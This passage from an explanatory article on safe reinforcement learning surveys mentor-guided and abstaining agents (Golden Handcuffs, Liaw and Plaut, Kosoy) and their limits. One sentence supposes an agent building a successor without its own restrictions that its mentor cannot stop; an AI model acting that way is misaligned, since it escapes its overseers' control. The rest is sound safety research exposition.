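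The safety guarantee covers that case because it applies to any event that a program can recognise from the history. If L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor has caused it. The prior gives some weight to every computable environment, including those in which the first occurrence of the event gives a reward of −L from then on. Shorter programs get more weight, so the agent is most cautious about events that are simple to describe.

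The required L doubles with each additional bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. For a program of 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, L must be at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The bound on the agent's performance contains a term of order L²T^(2/3), so with L this large it is uninformative for more than 10¹⁸⁰ steps. The agent may learn much faster than this, but the two theorems do not guarantee both safety and good performance on any realistic timescale.

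### Learning when to do nothing

A mentor may not be available for every deployed system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking. In each round, the agent sees its situation and either does nothing, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works in one familiar situation and that the policy's reward changes gradually with distance from that situation.

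The agent follows the policy only within a distance of log T from the familiar situation and always abstains outside that area. A single mistake inside the area can lose at most about L × log T, or about 9 when L = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, and later gains can make up for it. The agent divides the area into small cells, tries the policy in each and stops using it in cells where the results are clearly bad. If one number describes each situation and distant situations are rare, the regret grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithms.

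Liaw and Plaut also show that the caution is necessary. If situations vary so widely that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution doesn't help if every situation is far from the familiar one. If all are at distance T, a single try may lose about LT, while abstaining forever may give up a total of T, so by the same two-environment argument, regret must grow in proportion to T.

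The model also requires a safe way to do nothing. A trading program can stop trading, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop. Liaw and Plaut add that no mistake in their model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss.

### Objections to relying on a mentor

The most obvious difficulty is that the mentor has to be safe. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier post on Kosoy's approach, concedes that its version of this condition is unrealistic for humans, because it assumes that the mentor can already avoid any catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues require only that the agent be nearly as safe as the mentor, but the agent then inherits the mentor's risk. Over 100 million steps, a mentor with a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe per step has about a 10% chance of causing one.

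The mentor does not have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never take some very dangerous series of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they would not recognise the danger. An agent that stays with what the mentor does benefits from this, whereas a supervisor who only vetoes bad proposals would have to spot the danger. The advantage weakens if the agent has already created a situation that the mentor never would have. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each of their mentors inherits the results of earlier actions by other policies, and that a mentor may be unable to stop a successor that the agent has built without the same restrictions.

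The agent must also recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure distances between situations perfectly, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem. The agent does not need to know L or understand why two situations are alike, but the distances must reflect differences in risk. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, the two spots would still be close together on a measure based on size alone, and the agent would not ask for help when it should.

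Several of these agents are impossible to run or would need a great deal of computation. Mentee is an idealised agent that reasons about every computable environment. No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, though Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it. Kosoy's algorithm avoids this problem by assuming a finite list of hypotheses, but few real environments would fit one. Plaut and colleagues' method needs no such list, but the version they spell out compares a very large set of possible mentor policies.

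Safety also limits what the Golden Handcuffs agent can achieve. It treats good and bad surprises alike, so it can't be the first to reach a simple, beneficial outcome that its mentors can't reach. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to establish that they are safe.

Training in simulation can teach an agent about any danger its designers thought to include. A simulated crash can be undone, so the agent could make its hundred fatal mistakes there and begin real work with a good policy. But Kosoy argues that a simulation does not capture every detail of the physical world, and Plaut and colleagues expect sufficiently general agents to meet new situations after deployment. An agent that meets a danger its designers left out faces the same problem as in Kosoy's two environments, and may be worse off if its training has made it confident. Simulation and mentors therefore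 work best together. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation it meets.
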